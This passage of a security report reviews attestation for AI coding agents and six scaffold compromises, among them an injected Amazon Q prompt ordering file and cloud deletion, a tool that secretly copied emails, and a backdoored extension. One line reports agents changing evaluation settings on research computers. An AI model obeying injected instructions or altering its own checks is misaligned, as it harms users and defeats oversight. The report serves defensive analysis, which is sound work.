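A company may not know which protections it is approving. Zhu and colleagues also reviewed 40 coding agents for ten security mechanisms. They confirmed 175 cases in which a product had a mechanism, not counting automatic approval, which is safer when off. In 83 of those cases, users had to turn the mechanism on. For the 13 closed-source products, the evidence was insufficient or conflicting in 69 of the 130 pairings of product and mechanism. A company could hash one of these products and get a match every day without knowing whether the product restricts file access.

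One remedy is to check what prompted an action. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one of the invitations contains a request for the user's salary details. The check blocks the salary lookup because the task covers only the calendar and the request came from an untrusted source, whether or not the request is identified as an attack.

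### Identity and behaviour

Supporters of attestation can reply that it was designed to establish identity, not good behaviour. Lin and colleagues set out to prove which code is running and who is operating it. Zhou says that the certificates govern an agent's identity and capabilities, and leaves the content of its data to other methods. Zhou's signed records can help an investigator find where a prompt injection entered, but they don't stop the attack.

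Zhou also gives a theoretical reason not to expect more. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its output is safe. Even checking that an agent ran its declared model usually means running the model again, so a company that did this for every output would use at least half its computing power on checking. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular simple program is safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an agent built on a large language model.

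The reply is a fair defence of attestation, but it doesn't help a company that gives an agent access to its code solely because the measurement matches. That company is relying on whoever approved the scaffold to have judged its behaviour correctly.

Identity still matters for safety because it connects test results to the agent that is running. Suppose the company tests version 2.1 of the repair agent on 1,000 bug reports and finds harmful changes in three cases. The company can expect a similar rate on similar reports if a reliable measurement matches version 2.1, but the test results may no longer apply if it doesn't. Even with a match, the tests are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a bug report that an attacker has written to mislead it.

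## How scaffold modifications have been found in practice

Since 2025, security companies and software vendors have published accounts of several changes to the scaffolds of real agents. Most of the changes reached users through ordinary software updates, and outside researchers discovered most of them. None of the accounts describes a discovery made through attestation.

### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

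Five of the best-documented cases are incidents. A sixth is a flaw in the code editor Cursor that researchers found and no attacker is known to have used.

| Case | What changed | First known change | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's tool approvals | The command behind an approved tool could change without a new approval | None known | Check Point researchers, who were testing Cursor's approvals | Cursor fixed the flaw 13 days after their report |
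| Amazon Q Developer extension | A new prompt told the agent to delete files and cloud resources | 13 July 2025 | AWS, after a report from outside researchers | 5 days until removal, including 27 hours after release |
| postmark-mcp email tool | One new line sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address | 17 September 2025 | Koi, whose automated detector flagged a change in behaviour | 9 days at most |
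| Cline command-line agent | A new setup instruction installed a second program | 17 February 2026 | Cline's post-mortem doesn't say | 8 hours until a corrected version |
| Claude Code settings file | A new entry restarted malware whenever the agent started | May 2026 | An outside researcher found the first infected packages | 20 minutes for those packages, unknown for the settings files |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | New code at the start of the extension installed a backdoor | 29 October 2026 | Phorion, a security company, found the backdoor in the extension's code | About 11 hours until removal |

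Cursor, whose built-in agent can use MCP tools, asked users to approve each tool once and tied the approval to the tool's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that changing the tool's command later triggered no new request, an example of Rashidi's "checked once and trusted forever". Since the fix of 29 July 2025, even adding a space triggers a new request. In MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 4 August. AWS reported a related flaw in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). Amazon's coding assistant could run commands from a project's configuration files once the user had chosen to trust the project.

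That assistant, Amazon Q Developer, was also the target of the July 2025 incident, which became public through 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the events from public logs. Someone added the malicious prompt on 13 July, and Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. A developer removed it late on 18 July, and a clean version followed within five hours.

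Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has given two slightly different accounts of the discovery. The first version of its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) credited security researchers with reporting the change. In the revised version, AWS says it found the change while investigating a weakness in its build service that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported. The malicious code reached users but never ran because it contained a syntax error.

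The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which copied its name. The security company Koi found a new line of code in version 1.0.16 that forwarded email, after its detector compared the package's behaviour with that of earlier versions. The developer then deleted the package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, but copies already installed kept forwarding email.

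An intruder used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline, with an instruction to install a second, legitimate program (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). The attack did little harm. Cline's developers already knew about the underlying weakness, which a researcher had reported on 1 January and disclosed publicly on 9 February. After the disclosure, they tried to cancel their publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one.

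*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes a worm that spread through about 170 packages on npm and PyPI in May 2026. The attack started with 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, all published within six minutes. An outside researcher noticed them after 20 minutes, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. On developers' machines, the worm also edited Claude Code's settings file, which is part of the agent's scaffold. Soon afterwards, another worm planted start-up commands in the configuration files of seven development tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*.

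Cursor estimated that the October case affected at most 5,000 people (Help Net Security, *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, 2026). The malicious copy appeared under the real publisher's name. Hall found that it looked like the standard extension apart from the added code (*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, 2026).

Scaffold modifications can come from inside an organization. According to OpenAI, some of its own agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers in July 2026.

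### What each approach would probably have revealed

The verdicts below are inferred, because nobody has reported running any of the four approaches against these changes. They assume that a company's reference values describe the last version before the change. Checks at issuance and at every request compare the same hashes, so they share a column.

| Case | Comparing hashes at issuance or at every request | Repeated measurement from protected hardware | Runtime indicators |
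|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor flaw | Yes, if the hash covers the tool's command | Probably, when the new command starts a program | Probably, when the new command starts a program |
| Amazon Q | Yes, if the hash covers the extension's code | Only if it hashes the extension's files | No, because the code never ran |
| postmark-mcp | Yes, if the hash covers the tool's code | Only if it hashes the tool's files | Perhaps, from the email service's logs |
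| Cline | Yes, if the hash covers the whole package | Probably, when the second program installs | Probably, when the second program installs |
| Claude Code settings | Yes, if the hash covers the settings file | Probably, when the malware starts | Yes, if a monitor watches the file |
| Claude Code extension | Yes, if the hash covers the extension's code | Probably, when the backdoor contacts an unknown server | Probably, within seconds |

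The conditions in the second column matter. In the Cline case, the agent's main program was identical to the one in the previous release (Rizwan reports that the SHA-256 hashes matched), so a company that measured only that program would have found no change. The line added to postmark-mcp required no change to the tool's description, so Goswami's checksum for the agent would have matched, as would the definition hash in a tool attestation record. Zhou's certificates cover a tool's code when that code is open, and would probably have caught the line unless the issuer had approved a range of versions that included 1.0.16.

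The altered Claude Code extension was available for 11 hours, so even checks run only at half-hourly renewals would have revealed a mismatch well within that time. But the backdoor started as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the agent needed to contact any service. Refusing the agent a credential could have kept it out of the company's repository, but the attacker would still have had access to the developer's machine.

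Phorion and Cursor both warned that the backdoor could survive removal of the extension. After a clean reinstall, the scaffold would match its reference value again, but the attacker could still log in. Cursor advised owners to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace any credentials those machines could reach.

Protected hardware would have been hard to use in most of these cases, because the software ran mainly on developers' own machines, where agents seldom run in a TEE. In addition, much of the altered code was JavaScript, which Linux's log of loaded programs can miss. Spina and colleagues' framework would therefore have needed to rely on later signs, such as new processes and network connections.

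Runtime indicators look strongest in the October case. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real, and that a monitor should catch a coding extension installing remote-access keys within seconds. The postmark-mcp line would have been harder to spot, because the hidden copies probably left through the same email service as legitimate messages. A monitor on the agent's machine would have recorded a familiar destination, and only the recipient list would have looked odd.

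A monitor also needs the right rule before an attack. *Mini Shai-Hulud Claude Code or VS Code Persistence Hook Injection Analytic* (Beardslee, 2026) provides a rule for detecting the May worm's edits to Claude Code's settings, but it was published on 14 May, three days after the first malicious packages appeared. The rule looks for edits by processes that resemble the worm, so it could miss the same edit by different malware. Checking the settings file against a stored hash would detect both, but it would also flag every legitimate edit.

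A reference value helps only if the system compares it with the code it runs. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. All four tools could tie a plugin to the hash of a reviewed version, but none verified that the code they loaded matched that hash.

### When the approved version is malicious

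The verdicts change if a company accepts its suppliers' updates automatically. Suppose the repair agent's supplier releases a version with a backdoor, and the company's pipeline registers its hash as the new reference value. Every agent that runs the malicious version then passes each check, whether at issuance, at every request or once a minute from protected hardware, and an agent still running the safe old version may fail. Attestation handles this case worst, and at least four of the five incidents in the table began with a malicious or unauthorised release that such a pipeline could have accepted.

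A supplier's signature can show where software came from, but not whether it is safe. The malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of how and where software was built, at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard. Hartman calls this the first documented case of npm malware with such a record. The record was genuine because TanStack's own release system had built and published the packages.

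Cline had adopted provenance records three months earlier, in response to its own incident. These records would probably have exposed the unauthorised February release, which someone published with a stolen token, outside the normal release process. But they would not have revealed the malicious code in Amazon Q, because it was in the official repository and Amazon's own process included it in a release.

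#### Independent review

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the author review each change before release. In the Amazon Q case, the intruder committed code with a token that had too many permissions, and Zenity Labs could not determine how the change reached the main branch. Three people reviewed the fix, which Zenity Labs notes was unusual for that project. Requiring a second person's approval for every change might have stopped the malicious prompt, provided the stolen token couldn't override that requirement.

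A customer can add its own review of an update before registering a new reference value. This takes time, and a reviewer can miss a single line, especially in an extension like Claude Code's, whose supplier compresses the code until people can hardly read it. The reviewer also has to be independent of the pipeline that delivers the update, in case an intruder controls that pipeline.

#### Comparison of versions

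A line-by-line comparison shows where two versions differ, which a hash does not, so it makes a small malicious change much easier to find. Koi found one new line in postmark-mcp this way. Cline's investigators compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release and found that only one file had changed. They then compared every package published on npm during the period of exposure with the source code it should have come from, and found no other unauthorised version.

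Comparing copies from different sources can also reveal tampering. An Anthropic employee said that the copies of the Claude Code extension on the company's official channels were unaffected, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). A user who compared the hashes of Cursor's copy and the official copy of the same version should therefore have found a mismatch. This wouldn't have worked for Amazon Q, because the official release was itself malicious.

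Hartman recommends pinning each package to an exact version and checking its hash against a known-good baseline. This protects a company that already has a safe version, but someone still has to decide when a new version is good enough to become the baseline.

#### Delayed updates

A company can wait before accepting a release, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first. The cases give a rough idea of how long a wait would have been enough:

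| Case | From release to a correction or public warning | Would a 24-hour wait have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 8 hours | Yes |
| Claude Code extension | About 11 hours | Yes |
| Amazon Q | 31 hours | No |
| postmark-mcp | Up to 9 days | Possibly not |

Waiting ten days before installing updates would have covered all four, as well as the TanStack packages that a researcher found after 20 minutes. But it would also have left Cursor's users exposed to the approval flaw for another ten days after the fix came out. Waiting also depends on other people installing or inspecting the update first, and an attacker who expects the delay could write code that does nothing for the first two weeks. A sensible compromise is probably to delay routine updates and review urgent security fixes immediately.

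Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* likewise advises companies to control updates to their coding tools and to keep checking how each component behaves after adopting it. The continued checks address malicious code that stays inactive during the waiting period before adoption.

#### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list of software releases, similar to the certificate transparency logs used for websites. Suppliers add each release to the list, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A supplier can check the list for releases it didn't make, and a customer can refuse any version that isn't on it.

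If Anthropic had logged the hash of each official release and Cursor had accepted only logged hashes, the altered extension would have failed the check. The log would have helped less against the malicious TanStack packages, because the project's own release system would have entered them as genuine, but any maintainer watching the log would have noticed 84 unexpected entries in six minutes. A log preserves evidence for people to examine and makes it hard for a supplier to deny having released a version, but it doesn't show whether that version is safe.

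Measurements become useful again once somebody has identified a bad version. AWS published the SHA-256 hash of Amazon Q 1.84.0 so that customers could recognise it. A company that attests its agents could delete that hash from its reference values and find the machines to investigate by searching its records for agents that had reported it.

### What the case reports can't show

These reports include only modifications that someone discovered, so short times to discovery may reflect which changes people find more than how quickly they find them. A backdoor that connects to an unknown server every minute is likely to end up in a report, but a new line in a prompt that slightly loosens the rules on editing login code might never do so.

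The cases also come mostly from widely distributed software, which security companies scan because many customers use it. If an insider changed the system prompt of a company's private repair agent, no researcher at Koi or Phorion would have a copy to compare, and the change could last much longer than the hours or days in the table.

Even in well-documented cases, the date of the first change can be uncertain. Koi describes a tool that worked properly for 15 versions and could earn its users' trust for months before turning malicious. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded postmark-mcp on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version two days later. The nine-day upper limit on detection time depends on that release date and on OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), a database entry that listed the package as malicious on 26 September. Koi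 probably noticed earlier, but its report doesn't date the alert.

Accounts of the October incident differ on its extent. Hall names one malicious version of the Claude Code extension, 2.1.313, while Cursor's notice also lists 2.1.312. Help Net Security first reported that the malicious copy was on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors share, and later added that Sharma disputed this. A company that searched its machines for only one version, or only for copies from one marketplace, could have missed an infected copy.

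There is no estimate, even a rough one, of how long the edits to Claude Code's settings file went undetected. Researchers know when the first malicious packages appeared, but each developer's file changed at a different time, and some developers may never have looked at theirs. CISA's entry of "none" for exploitation of the Cursor flaw is similarly limited, because it covers only what was known on one day in August 2025.

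### How many companies attest their agents

No published survey or telemetry appears to measure how many deployments attest their agents' configurations. The nearest figures are counts such as downloads of TRACE's reference library or the number of coding agents that offer a particular security setting.

The September flaw suggests that adoption was low, at least for plugins. Four of the best-known coding agents had the reviewed hash available but skipped the comparison, so a company that relied on their built-in protection wasn't checking its plugins, even if its policy required it to. The agents' developers or customers could have added a separate check, but there is no public count of how many did.

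Many companies may also lack a complete list of what to measure, and a company can't attest a tool if it doesn't know that its agents are using it. Koi says that developers adopt MCP servers on their own and that the servers don't appear in their employers' inventories. Koi sells a product for monitoring such tools and gives no figures for this claim.
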